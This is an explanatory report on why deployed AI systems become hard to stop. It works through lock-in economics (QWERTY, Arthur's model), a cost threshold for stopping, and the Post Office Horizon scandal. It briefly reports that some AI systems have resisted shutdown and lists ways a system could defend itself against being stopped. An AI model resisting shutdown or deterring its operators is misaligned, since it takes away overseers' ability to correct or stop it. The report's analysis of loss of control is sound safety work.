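# When a deployed AI system becomes hard to stop: legal and economic lock-in

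## What stopping a deployed AI system involves

British foreign ministry officials asked Oliver Sourbut whether someone can simply unplug an AI system that people already use if it turns out to do harm, and his essay *Can't we just unplug it?* sets out his answer. President Trump hinted in 2026 that the means to stop AI systems exist, saying that we "always have something to stop them", as Scribner (2026) reported in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

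Most AI systems now in use are technically easy to stop because they run on servers that a company owns or rents, and that company can cut the power, the network connection or customers' access. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, called a local cut-off "probably technically trivial", but said companies have incentives not to use one because a shutdown would harm their operations and competitive position. Nicolas Papernot, a computer security professor at the University of Toronto, said in NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?* that whoever deployed an AI agent (a program that can act on its own) can deny it computing power, but that this stops more legitimate work as businesses and public services build AI into what they do.

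Some systems are technically harder to stop. A program that has copied itself onto many devices can't be shut down from one place, and a few AI systems have resisted shutdown. Lock-in is a different problem, in which the operator is able to shut the system down but doesn't, for legal or economic reasons.

### Ways of stopping, and who can do it

Stopping a deployed AI system can mean pausing it temporarily, withdrawing it from its users, or retiring it permanently. Slowing development, which means delaying the training or release of new models, is separate because it leaves the systems already in use running.

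Official terms differ from the ones used here. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 3*, "withdrawal" means keeping a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market, while "recall" covers taking a system out of service or disabling its use. What most people would call withdrawing an AI system is therefore closer to the Act's "recall". AI companies also have their own terms. In Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a "deprecated" model still works but has a retirement date and a recommended successor, and requests to a "retired" model fail. The company gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. It has also promised to keep the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, so Anthropic, but not its customers, could in principle bring a retired model back.

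The provider makes or sells the system, and the deployer uses it in its own work. A provider can stop a system for every customer at once, including customers who want to keep it, whereas a deployer can stop only its own use. Regulators and courts can order either one to stop.

In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) examined 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm and found 241 in which something interrupted the system. Private decisions accounted for 76, including Microsoft's decision to take its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016 after it began producing racist output. Government agencies made 58 of the stops, as when California's motor vehicle department suspended Pony.ai's driverless-testing permit in 2021. Courts ordered 41, among them a halt to facial recognition in the São Paulo metro. Platforms and cloud companies made 34 by cutting a system off from the infrastructure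 it ran on. Only 32 came from a cut-off built into the system itself, the mechanism that "kill switch" brings to mind.

These proportions are rough. Two language models did the first sorting, and in roughly a fifth of the incidents they disagreed about what had stopped the system. Stops that worked quietly are also unlikely to have made the news and so entered the database. Still, the gap between 209 stops by institutions and 32 by built-in devices is wide enough to support Perez's conclusion that stopping a system is the work of institutions, which need authority, evidence and some plan for what happens next as well as a switch.

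### Dependence and lock-in

Lock-in begins with that last requirement. Lock-in is a state in which the switching cost is so high that people keep a technology even when they would not choose it afresh. The switching cost is the money, retraining, rebuilding, lost work and legal exposure involved in moving an organisation from one system to another. Lock-in often comes about through path dependence, which means that today's outcome depends on the order of past events, including small or accidental ones. Increasing returns, where a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it, can make the effect of an early accident permanent.

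An organization can become dependent on one vendor's AI system or on AI in general. An insurer that uses one company's model to sort claims is in vendor lock-in if its forms, staff training and software fit only that model. This lock-in ends when the insurer switches to a rival's model. If the insurer has also dismissed the people who used to sort claims by hand, it can change suppliers but still needs some AI system to do the work. Competition among suppliers does not reduce this second kind of lock-in.

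A fallback, meaning a tested way of doing the work without the system, would reduce lock-in. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how control over AI could fail, points out that an organisation may keep both legal authority over a system and physical access to it, but find it increasingly hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. The fallback must also be unaffected by the fault. A second copy of the same model keeps the service running through a power cut, but it doesn't help if the model itself is the problem.

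Fallbacks tend to decay, so removing an AI system does not restore the organisation to how it was before. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, describes what remains: staff who have lost practice in judging cases, procedures that still assume a machine-made score, and records full of the old system's classifications. His account is mostly a chain of plausible mechanisms, and he says there is little public evidence of what happens inside companies after a withdrawal.

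Sourbut's essay places dependence among six properties that make a system hard to unplug:

- **Rapidity.** The system gains power or impact too fast for anyone to react.
- **Imperceptibility.** Nobody notices its growing power, or the harm it tends towards, until too late.
- **Robustness.** It has no single point of failure, so that switching off one part leaves the rest running.
- **Dependence.** People benefit from its continued operation, and removing it would damage other things they value. Sourbut's comparisons are large banks and energy production.
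- **Defence.** The system can act against an attempt to stop it, or deter one. Under this heading he lists weapons, cyber capabilities and propaganda, and also legal and normative protection.
- **Expansionism.** It replicates, spreads or grows, which tends to bring the other properties with it.

Any one of these properties can be enough to make a system hard to stop, and Sourbut does not claim the list is complete. Legal and economic lock-in covers the fourth property and one item from the fifth, legal protection. Neither requires the system to have aims of its own. Sourbut expected the earliest difficulties to come from dependence, with emotional attachment to AI systems perhaps contributing as much as economic need.

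He also sees that dependence works in two ways. It makes stopping less desirable for everyone, because something of value would be lost. It also gives the particular people who stand to lose a reason to resist, so the question of whether "we" can unplug the system becomes a dispute about who "we" are. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, using a hazard analysis method from safety engineering. The people in charge may recognise that they ought to take a system offline but be unwilling to do it because revenue depends on the system, a service would fail without it, powerful investors object, or the managers have staked their own reputations on it. They derived this list by reasoning about how control can fail, so it does not show how common each motive is.

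### What opacity adds

A system is opaque if its operators or the people it affects cannot find out why it produces its outputs. Most current AI systems are opaque to some degree, because their behaviour comes from numbers fitted in training rather than rules written by engineers. Opacity makes stopping a system harder in three ways.

A fault is hard to prove. An insurer may see that its model refuses a suspicious number of valid claims from one town, but the refusals could also be due to chance or to something true about those claims. With ordinary software, an engineer could read the rule to find out. With an opaque model, the engineer can only look at more outputs, and Sourbut notes that observation alone cannot give general guarantees about how a system will behave. The operator cannot prove that the model is sound either. Opacity therefore makes the system harder to stop if critics must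 first prove a fault, and easier to stop if the operator must prove that it is safe.

The faulty part of a system is also hard to separate from the rest. Between 2014 and 2017, Amazon built an experimental recruiting tool that gave job applicants one to five stars based on ten years of past hiring. Most of the people hired had been men, and the model learned to mark down résumés that contained the word "women's". According to Frimpong, Amazon could not reliably correct the bias and dropped the project. No separate component held the bias, so Amazon could not remove it and keep the rest of the tool, though a reduced version stayed in limited use into 2018. Amazon's recruiters had consulted the tool without relying on it alone, which probably made it easier to drop than it would be for a company whose work had come to depend on the model.

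Finally, the function is hard to rebuild elsewhere. Nobody has a full description of what an opaque system does, so the deployer cannot give one to a new supplier or a team of clerks. Even the provider has trouble reproducing a model's behaviour. Anthropic offers users ways to recreate the character of a retired model in a newer one but concedes that these "can only go so far". Deployers have to find the differences by testing, which costs money before they have decided whether to switch. *The Challenger* (2025), a mathematical study of when to replace one machine-learning model with another, counts the cost of evaluating the new model separately from the one-time cost of putting it into production, which covers integration, deployment and disruption.

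### When stopping pays: a worked example

A simple condition shows how these pieces fit together. Let *p* be the probability that a suspected fault is real, *H* the harm still to come if it is real and the system keeps running, and *S* the cost of stopping. An operator that compares expected costs stops when

*p* × *H* > *S*,

or, put another way, when *p* is larger than *S*/*H*. The left-hand side is the simplest form of what the EU AI Act calls risk, a combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

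In the insurer example, with invented figures, someone suspects that the model wrongly refuses valid claims. If they are right, the model will cause another $48 million of harm if it keeps running. At launch, the insurer still employs its old claims team, and stopping the model costs $0.6 million. Stopping is worthwhile if the probability that the suspicion is correct exceeds 0.6/48, or a little over 1%, so one credible complaint is enough to justify it.

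Two years later the team has gone. Stopping the system now costs 20 million: 12 million from disruption while claims pile up, 5 million for a replacement, and 3 million in legal costs. The threshold for stopping is now 20/48, or about 42%. An auditor who put the chance of a fault at 25% would have had ample reason to stop the system at launch but no longer has enough, even though the evidence and the fault are the same.

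So far the insurer has counted all the harm as its own. Suppose instead that nine tenths of it falls on policyholders who never recover their money. The insurer then weighs its own 4.8 million share of the harm against the 20 million cost of stopping, so it keeps the system running even when it is certain of the fault.

| Situation | Cost of stopping | Harm the operator counts | Stops when *p* exceeds |
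|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 0.6 million | 48 million | about 1% |
| At launch, bearing a tenth of the harm | 0.6 million | 4.8 million | 12.5% |
| Two years later | 20 million | 48 million | about 42% |
| Two years later, bearing a tenth of the harm | 20 million | 4.8 million | never |

With these figures, an operator that bears less than about 42% of the harm will never stop in the second year. Liability rules matter because they set that share. A regulator or court that counts the full 48 million in harm may rightly order a stop even when the operator, counting only its own share, would lose by stopping.

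The breakdown of *S* also shows what each kind of lock-in contributes. If only one supplier's model has the fault and a rival's can take over at once, there is no disruption, so *S* falls to 8 million and the threshold to about 17%. If every available model shares the fault, *S* stays at 20 million. An insurer that had kept enough trained staff to cut the disruption from 12 million to 3 million would face a threshold of 23%, whichever supplier was at fault. Opacity makes the threshold harder to reach, because it lowers the *p* that anyone can demonstrate and raises the cost of a replacement.

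The condition leaves out a lot, including the option of waiting for better evidence. Suppose the 48 million would accrue evenly over 24 months, a one-month audit would settle the question, and *p* is one half. In the second year, stopping at once costs 20 million. Waiting for the audit has an expected cost of 11 million, since there is an even chance of 2 million in further harm plus the 20 million cost of stopping, and an even chance of no cost. At launch, stopping at once costs less than waiting, at 0.6 million against 1.3 million. A high cost of stopping therefore gives an operator a good reason to ask for another study. But an audit of an opaque system may settle nothing, and the cost of stopping may keep rising during the audit.

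*S* covers only the cost of leaving, so it also omits the benefits the system would have continued to provide. If the model would have saved the insurer a further 10 million over the same period, the threshold should rise to about 63%. The clerks it replaced also refused valid claims. Under the definition, a system that is expensive to stop is locked in only if the operator, starting afresh today with what it now knows, would not choose it again.

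*H* excludes past harm because stopping cannot undo it, but past harm can still raise *S*. If customers or courts treat stopping as an admission of fault, every earlier refusal could lead to a claim, and the legal cost of 3 million grows with each month the system has run.

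## The typewriter keyboard and the economics of lock-in

The insurer in the worked example faced a far higher cost of stopping in its second year than at launch, because its work had become organized around the model. Economists developed their explanation for this kind of increase largely through a debate about typewriter keyboards. The QWERTY layout dates from the 1870s. The economic historian Paul David used the layout to argue that a market can settle on a technology partly by accident and then fail to leave it.

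### How QWERTY won

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced the layout to a mechanical fault. Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. The metal bars that carried the letters tended to jam when a typist struck keys in quick succession. The bars hit the paper out of her sight, so she discovered the damage only when she lifted the carriage. Sholes spent about six years rearranging the keys to reduce the jams. The arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873, and its mechanics finished the layout. They put R in the top row, which let a salesman type the brand name TYPE WRITER using only that row.

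QWERTY was not yet dominant at the start of the 1880s, when the United States had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. The typewriter that used it cost $125, and the business had been close to bankruptcy in 1878. Inventors were already finding ways to avoid typebar jams, including machines with no typebars. The Hammond and Blickensderfer typewriters first came with an "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row, DHIATENSOR, held ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was converging on QWERTY, just as the engineering reason for it disappeared, and over the next decade the makers of the rival machines began to offer it too.

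David's explanation depends on touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and which typists learned from the start on Remington's layout. In his account, three features of the new trade then combined to lock in that layout.

One reason for QWERTY's lock-in was technical interrelatedness, meaning that a typewriter and the skill of typing on its layout are each worth little without the other. When an office bought a QWERTY machine, QWERTY became slightly more attractive to the next person choosing a typing course, whose choice in turn made it slightly more attractive to the next office. This created economies of scale across the whole system of machines, typists and typing schools, so the cost of using QWERTY fell as its share grew. Expectations also helped, since a layout could win merely because people thought it would.

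The remaining cause was the quasi-irreversibility of investment. Retraining a typist was expensive, while changing a machine's keys was cheap and became cheaper as typebars went out of use, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. Employers had little reason to pay for retraining, because a retrained typist could take the skill to another firm. David pointed out that the wartime US Navy, not an ordinary employer, had tried teaching typists a different layout.

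This asymmetry between machines and typists is the most useful part of the account for anyone who wants to stop a system. The parts that are easy to change adapt to the parts that are hard to change, and the hard part need not be the technology. A company can often replace one AI model with another quickly, while its procedures and the skills of its staff still depend on some model doing the work.

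### Arthur's model

W. Brian Arthur, an economist then at Stanford University, set out the mathematical model in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. He published a later version in 1989 as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*.

Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. Adopters arrive one at a time. Each needs a replacement because her old machine has worn out, so she picks whichever technology benefits her more at that moment and keeps it from then on. Half of the adopters lean towards A and half towards B. But each technology also becomes more beneficial as more people adopt it, because experience accumulates and the designs improve.

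Let *m* be the number of people who have already chosen A and *n* the number who have chosen B, so that A's lead is *d* = *m* − *n*. When the two are equally common, an A-leaning adopter gets *g*₁ more from A than from B, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds *r*₁ to its payoff for her. She chooses A as long as

*g*₁ + *r*₁ × *m* > *r*₁ × *n*, that is, as long as *d* > −*g*₁/*r*₁.

A B-leaning adopter gets *g*₂ more from B at equal numbers and gains *r*₂ from each earlier adopter. She chooses B as long as

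*g*₂ + *r*₂ × *n* > *r*₂ × *m*, that is, as long as *d* < *g*₂/*r*₂.

The values −*g*₁/*r*₁ and *g*₂/*r*₂ are the switching thresholds. While A's lead lies between them, each adopter chooses the technology she leans toward. Above the upper threshold even B-leaning adopters choose A, and below the lower one even A-leaning adopters choose B.

To an observer who knows every preference and payoff but not who will arrive next, the next adopter is equally likely to prefer either technology. Between the thresholds, the lead is therefore a random walk, equally likely to rise or fall by one with each arrival. Past either threshold, both kinds of adopter choose the leading technology and its lead keeps growing, so the thresholds are absorbing barriers. A random walk between two such barriers eventually reaches one of them with probability one, and from then on one technology wins every new adopter.

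Suppose each adopter values her preferred technology 5 more than the other, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value. When A leads by 5 adopters, someone who prefers B is indifferent, and we assume she chooses B. When A leads by 6, she chooses A.

| A's lead over B | A-leaning adopter picks | B-leaning adopter picks | What the lead does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 or lower | B | B | always falls |
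| −5 to 5 | A | B | rises or falls, with equal chances |
| 6 or higher | A | A | always rises |

From a lead of *d*, the next lead is *d* + 1 or *d* − 1, and the average of their squares is *d*² + 1, so the squared lead grows by one per adoption on average. It starts at 0 and reaches 36 when the market locks in, so lock-in takes 36 adoptions on average. This average falls to about 29 if indifferent adopters toss a coin, as in the web exposition *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*. Lock-in can also happen after only six adoptions, because one time in 32 the first six adopters all lean the same way.

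In Arthur's model, an observer can know the odds but not the winner in advance. If the B-leaning adopters preferred B by only 2, A would need a lead of 3 while B would still need 6, and A would win two times in three, after 18 adoptions on average. B would win the remaining third of the time because of the order in which adopters arrived. Where returns diminish with adoption, the barriers instead reflect the walk back towards the middle, so both technologies survive and early accidents average out.

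The outcome is also inflexible. Just after A locks in, at a lead of 6, a B-leaning adopter gains only 1 by choosing A, so a subsidy for B slightly above 1 would win her back. At a lead of 50, the subsidy would have to exceed 45 to win her back and 55 to win over A-leaning adopters as well. Small subsidies therefore fail to preserve the losing technology, while very large ones can drive out the winner.

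Finally, the outcome may be inefficient. Payoffs can grow at different rates as more people adopt each technology, so the one that would serve everyone better at scale may never attract its first users. Arthur suspected that something like this happened to the steam car. Petrol engines gained a small lead in North America in the late 1890s, manufacturers invested in them, and steam never caught up. He cited a 1970 study at NASA whose author concluded that a steam engine for cars could weigh about as much as a conventional one and cost no more in fuel. A rival that nobody has used for decades will look worse than it could have been, and so will a neglected fallback when an organisation compares it with its AI system.

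Arthur noted some of the model's limits himself. If the gains from experience run out, for example, both technologies can survive. The larger limit for this report is that adopters never give up their machines and must always use one technology or the other. The model therefore fits a company trying to leave one supplier's AI reasonably well, but it assumes lock-in to AI as such and can't explain it.

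### Was the keyboard a mistake?

David's version depended on QWERTY being worse than an alternative, the layout that August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented in the 1930s. David relied on Navy experiments from the 1940s in which, he wrote, the gain in speed repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis looked for the Navy's report and published their findings in "The Fable of the Keys" (1990). They presented them to general readers in "Typing Errors" (*Reason*, 1996).

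The report was so hard to find that they doubted whether the people who cited it had read it. A copy eventually turned up at Dvorak International. The Navy had retrained 14 typists on Dvorak machines, and after 83 hours their average speed had risen from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75 percent. A comparison group of 18 typists given further training on QWERTY gained 28 percent. But the Navy's researchers measured the two groups differently. They compared the Dvorak typists' first test with their last, and the average of the QWERTY typists' first four tests with the average of their last four. This raised the QWERTY group's starting speed and lowered its final one. Averaging the first four tests alone cut the group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent, was also the Navy's top expert on time-and-motion analysis, and according to Earle Strong, a Pennsylvania State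 University professor, he ran the experiment himself.

Strong ran his own test in the mid-1950s for the General Services Administration, which manages US government property and purchasing. Ten government typists needed well over 25 days, at four hours a day, to reach their old QWERTY speed on a Dvorak keyboard. They then kept training alongside ten matched typists who practised on QWERTY, and the QWERTY group improved faster. Strong advised the government not to convert.

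His test answered the government's question of whether to retrain people who could already type. It is weaker evidence about which keyboard a beginner should learn, because the Dvorak group had to overcome an old habit while learning a new one. David's account also predicts that retraining would be expensive. The stronger evidence against David comes from ergonomic studies, which, according to Liebowitz and Margolis, found an advantage for Dvorak of a few percentage points or none. If that is right, most people choosing afresh today would have little reason to avoid QWERTY, and a technology that people would choose again is not locked in, even if it became standard by accident.

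In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis turned this into a general test by distinguishing three degrees of path dependence. In the first degree, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm, as when someone parts his hair on the left once and does so for life. In the second degree, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known that at the time. The third degree is an error that people could have avoided or could still correct, because someone knows of a better, feasible arrangement that is not adopted. They argued that only the third degree is a market failure. If switching would cost more than it gained, keeping the existing arrangement is not an error.

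Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that the third degree should be rare. They used an example of Arthur's in which the first adopter gets 10 from technology A and 4 from B, but B becomes the better choice once more than thirty people use it. In Arthur's account, everyone picks A. Liebowitz and Margolis answered that if adopters know the payoffs and expect a large market, they can all choose B, and that if nobody knows the payoffs, nobody has made an avoidable mistake. If somebody does know, that person can make money from the knowledge. They recast the technologies as two towns where firms benefit from having neighbours. If everyone expects 100 firms, a landowner who held all of town A could profitably spend up to 1,450 on attracting early arrivals, and the owner of town B up to 2,090, so B should win. A patent holder can likewise spend money to attract early adopters to a technology.

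Their historical example was videotape. Sony began selling its Betamax recorder in 1975 and had the US market almost to itself for nearly two years. RCA launched VHS machines in 1977 with a four-hour tape, and within months they were outselling Betamax. This is consistent with Arthur's model if Sony's lead had not yet reached the threshold for lock-in, but it shows that a head start may matter less than it seems to.

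The three degrees also apply to stopping an AI system. An operator that buys a system whose harm nobody could have foreseen has made a second-degree error. If the harm then comes to light, and the benefits of a feasible way out would exceed its costs, keeping the system becomes a third-degree error. But the argument that somebody will profit from correcting the error is much weaker here than for keyboards. A rival supplier profits when a customer replaces one model with another, but nobody earns much when a customer stops using AI for a task, except perhaps whoever supplies the fallback. The people who bear the harm are often not customers.

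David declined for years to argue over the keyboard's history. When David (1999) replied, in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, he offered no new evidence on typing speeds and said this one case had received too much attention. He argued that path dependence does not require a bad outcome, because history can determine which of several equally efficient outcomes occurs. He also argued that where each adopter raises a technology's value for others, economic theory gives no general reason to expect the market to find the best option, so people who think it did should have to prove it. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey had asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not found it profitable to change keyboards. David thought the question circular, because an arrangement can be bad for everyone together even when no single firm can profit from leaving it.

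The burden-of-proof argument is fair but does not make the keyboard a better example. David's point about accounting is more valuable. Owners of an inherited system usually compare the cost of the next repair with the cost of starting again, and the repair usually looks cheaper. His example was the "millennium bug", the two-digit dates in old software that firms put off fixing for as long as they could, at a likely cost of $300 billion. Each decision to patch may be sensible given what came before, but the owners never consider the total cost of all the patches. An AI system can stay in use for years in this way.

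Later evidence supports only part of David's claim. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, tested stories about QWERTY's origins with probability theory and electronic search experiments, and the results supported David and Arthur on path dependence. But Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, found that QWERTY and its national variants, such as AZERTY, were highly efficient solutions to the problems of their own settings. Arthur had said in 1983 that in the most common real case, people adopt a technology for sound reasons, and by the time conditions change, users and equipment have adapted to it. Laboratory work gives the sceptics more support. According to *Battle of the Keys* (2021), on the history blog Jane Takes On History, Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested in 2009 whether experimental markets would stay with an inferior product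 and found none that did. But a laboratory experiment gives people little time to build careers, contracts or laws around a product, and these are what make a deployed AI system hard to stop.

### When the technology has laws around it

Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) limited their claim to private markets and wrote that less was known outside them. David (1994) had already begun to study this area in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, where he compared an organisation's essential information channels and codes to durable capital assets. An office's forms, file categories and reporting lines, like a factory's machinery, are expensive to set up and of little use for any other purpose. An AI system that writes its outputs into those categories becomes part of this specialised setup.

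In *Increasing returns, path dependence, and the study of politics* (2000), the political scientist Paul Pierson argued that politics is especially prone to the self-reinforcing processes Arthur described, and that some courses of action, once begun, can be almost impossible to reverse. He gave four reasons. In *Positive Feedback in the Political (Pierson's Path Dependence)* (2008), the Sunlight Foundation, an open-government group, found them easy to apply to the US Congress.

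Political change depends on collective action, so one person's effort is wasted unless enough others join in. Politics is also dense with institutions. Laws bind people who would rather opt out, and each new rule rests on older ones. People with political authority can use it to increase their advantage, for instance by rewriting the rules that others could use to remove them. Politics is also complex and opaque. A firm with a bad product sees its sales fall, but a ministry with a bad policy gets no signal as clear and can usually find another explanation for the results.

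These conditions remove much of what Liebowitz and Margolis relied on. In their example, a landowner who sees the better option can buy up the land and collect the gain, but nobody can buy a statute and keep the profit from repealing it. Customers can also leave a bad product one at a time, whereas changing a law requires enough people to act together, usually against opposition from those it benefits. Suppose a private insurer and a public benefits agency run the same faulty model. The insurer's managers can switch it off themselves. If the agency's rules require a machine-generated score before any payment, its managers may first need new rules, and until then stopping the model would stop the payments. Pierson offered a framework but did not measure how much firmer political lock-in is on average, so that question remains open, but the mechanism works whether or not the technology is inferior.

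Markets and politics can also reinforce each other. In *Understanding carbon lock-in*, Unruh (2000) argued that industrial economies had become locked into fossil fuels because the technology and the institutions around it developed together, forming what he called a "techno-institutional complex". For example, drivers want roads, fuel taxes pay for roads, and new roads bring more drivers. This cycle also produces highway agencies, engineering courses, car workers' unions and suburbs where life without a car is hardly possible. Carbon-saving alternatives may then fail to spread even where they appear to have both economic and environmental advantages.

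An owner can close a single coal plant, but the complex survives and another plant meets the demand. In a sequel, Unruh (2002) argued that escape might need forces from outside the system. The rapid growth of subsidised solar and wind power since then suggests that such forces can work, although fossil fuels still supply most of the world's energy. Seto, Davis and colleagues, in *Carbon Lock-In*, thought carbon especially prone to entrenchment because its infrastructure has large capital costs and lasts a long time. Makers usually replace AI models within a few years, which ought to make AI less rigid than a power grid, but data centres last longer, as do laws and job descriptions that assume AI will do the work.

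### Why the evidence comes late

The British technology-policy scholar David Collingridge described the resulting problem of timing before David or Arthur wrote about the keyboard. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that a technology is easy to change early on, when nobody knows enough about its effects to say what to change. He recalled that a British royal commission on the motor car, in the first decade of the twentieth century, worried most about the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads. By the time a technology's effects are clear, he wrote, industry and daily life have adapted to it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

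Arthur's model can put a rough number on this. Suppose A and B share a serious hidden fault and each new adoption has a 1 percent chance of revealing it (the figure is invented). In the example with preference gaps of 5, the market would lock in with the fault still undiscovered about 72 percent of the time. Even with a 10 percent chance per adoption, the fault would go undiscovered until after lock-in roughly one time in eight. In terms of the stopping condition, the cost of stopping starts to rise before anyone has the evidence to justify stopping.

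Collingridge recommended choosing technologies, and ways of introducing them, that people can correct cheaply once they discover a mistake, even when forecasts favor a less flexible choice. He did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. Following his advice, the insurer would have kept some of its claims staff handling claims after the model arrived. That expense begins at once, but the benefit comes only if something goes wrong, so in most years the insurer would have higher costs than a competitor that let its staff go.

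## The Post Office Horizon system: faulty software that courts presumed correct

Horizon, the accounting system in Britain's post offices, is conventional software, not AI. This report includes it because its record spans more than twenty years, longer than that of any AI system of comparable reach. The government-owned Post Office, which still uses Horizon, began installing it in 1999 and spent most of the next two decades insisting that it worked, while courts convicted people based on its errors.

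### How a software fault became a debt

Sub-postmasters run most British post offices. They are self-employed, work under contract and often have a shop on the same premises. Horizon recorded each sale, payment and delivery of cash and calculated how much money the branch should be holding. If the till held less, the branch had a shortfall, and the Post Office expected the sub-postmaster to pay it.

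A fault could raise Horizon's cash figure for a branch without any money having moved. In 2015 a sub-postmaster at Dalmellington in Scotland was recording the arrival of £8,000 in cash at an outlying branch when her screen froze. She pressed Enter several more times, and Horizon recorded another £8,000 with each press until the branch appeared to hold £32,000, leaving her £24,000 short. Other faults made a branch's own figures disagree with those in the central system. Fujitsu, the Japanese company that ran Horizon, could also alter a branch's accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing, though the Post Office denied this for years.

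Horizon gave sub-postmasters no way to register a dispute. They had to accept its figure to carry on trading into the next accounting period. Some who could not pay the shortfall declared cash they did not have and hoped that the mistake would come to light. This was false accounting, so a software fault could lead an honest person to commit a crime that prosecutors found easy to prove.

Courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous eleven years, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The Independent's *Post Office extends deal to use scandal-hit Horizon software* puts the UK total at around 1,000. Lower figures usually cover only the cases the Post Office brought itself, as any organisation in England and Wales may do. The Justice Gap, a legal magazine, counted 736 people prosecuted with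 Horizon evidence by the time of the first mass appeal in 2021. Many more people paid the false shortfalls out of their savings and never went to court. The public inquiry, led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, reported in July 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

### How the courts came to presume that computers work

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on computer evidence in a criminal trial to show that nobody had used the computer improperly, that it had been operating properly at the relevant times, and that any faults had not affected its output. This summary comes from Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer and lawyer, in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), a House of Lords transcript.

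The Post Office was among those who wanted this changed. Global Relay's *Pressure grows to rethink UK legal stance on computer evidence* describes a letter the Post Office sent in 1995 to the Law Commission, the body that advises on law reform, which had asked for views on the rules. According to the Law Gazette, the Post Office complained that a prosecution could fail merely because the evidence did not meet the technical requirements. In 1997 the commission recommended repealing the section, and Parliament did so in a 1999 Act that took effect the following year.

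Parliament put nothing in its place, so the courts fell back on a common-law presumption that judges had developed for devices such as traffic lights and speedometers. A court presumes that a machine was in working order unless there is evidence that it was not. In a Horizon case, the reasoning ran as follows:

1. The prosecutor produced Horizon's figures, which showed a shortfall.
2. The court presumed that Horizon had been working when it produced them.
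3. The sub-postmaster could displace the presumption, but only with some evidence that Horizon had malfunctioned.
4. If she managed that, the prosecutor had to prove that the system had been reliable. If she did not, the figures stood.

Almost everyone got stuck at the third step. A sub-postmaster could say that she had not taken the money, but Fujitsu held the records of Horizon's known errors. People accused on the basis of Horizon's data could not see how it worked, even though its engineers could in principle read every rule in it. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* describes how defendants could blame the system but had no means of proving that it was at fault. The Post Office had a legal duty to disclose evidence that might help the defence, but it was also the investigator, the alleged victim and the owner of the system. Andrew Green argues in *The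 justice system's role in non disclosure of Horizon material* that the Post Office's lawyers also used secret hearings to keep material about Horizon from defendants.

Lord Beamish, a Labour peer who has campaigned for the sub-postmasters for some fifteen years, told the Lords about June Tooby, who represented herself in a dispute over Capture, the accounting program some branches used before Horizon. He said the judge "dismissed her completely out of hand" when she explained why she thought the computer was wrong, according to Parallel Parliament's transcript.

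Convictions rose roughly tenfold after 1999, but Horizon and the new rule arrived almost together, so it is unclear from the figures how much of the damage the presumption caused. Section 69 had also been a weak safeguard. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted a store detective's word that a shop's tills were working, and Fujitsu employees would probably have given the Post Office whatever assurance the section required. Some of them testified in Horizon's favour even without that requirement. Many defendants pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid a theft charge, and in those cases nobody tested the evidence. The most one can fairly say is that the presumption removed the one point in a trial where a court would have had to ask whether Horizon worked, and made it easier for the Post Office to avoid checking for faults.

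### Why each conviction made an admission more expensive

At the Post Office, the legal consequences of stopping grew with every conviction, much as they grew with every month the model ran in the insurer example. Admitting a serious fault in 2001 would have called a few cases into question. By 2013, it would have called into question hundreds of cases and all the money that sub-postmasters had repaid without being prosecuted.

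In 2010, Post Office and Fujitsu staff met to discuss a Horizon fault that had produced mismatched accounts in dozens of branches. Their notes, which later came before the High Court, list the risks if branches found out, including a loss of confidence in Horizon, effects on pending court cases, and "ammunition" for branches that wanted to blame the system for later discrepancies. That autumn a jury convicted Seema Misra, a sub-postmaster in Surrey whose lawyers had repeatedly asked for more information about Horizon's faults. She went to prison while pregnant. Afterwards a Post Office lawyer told colleagues he hoped the case would deter other defendants from joining the "Horizon bashing bandwagon".

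Each conviction made it more damaging for the Post Office to admit that Horizon was faulty, and also looked like evidence that the software worked. The Post Office could cite the courts' repeated acceptance of Horizon as a reason to trust it, although the courts had accepted it largely because they presumed it worked.

In 2013 an outside barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had given expert evidence for it had failed to disclose faults he knew about. Prosecutions based on Horizon soon all but ended. Stopping them was easier by then than reopening old cases, and the Post Office did not tell the people already convicted about the advice. They learned of it only in 2020.

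The government offers each person with an overturned Horizon conviction a fixed £600,000, or a full assessment if they believe they lost more. At the fixed rate, compensation for ten convictions would cost £6 million, and for 900, £540 million. Nobody at the Post Office could have known this amount before ministers set it in 2023, so the figures illustrate how the incentive to defend the convictions grew with their number, not what anyone calculated at the time.

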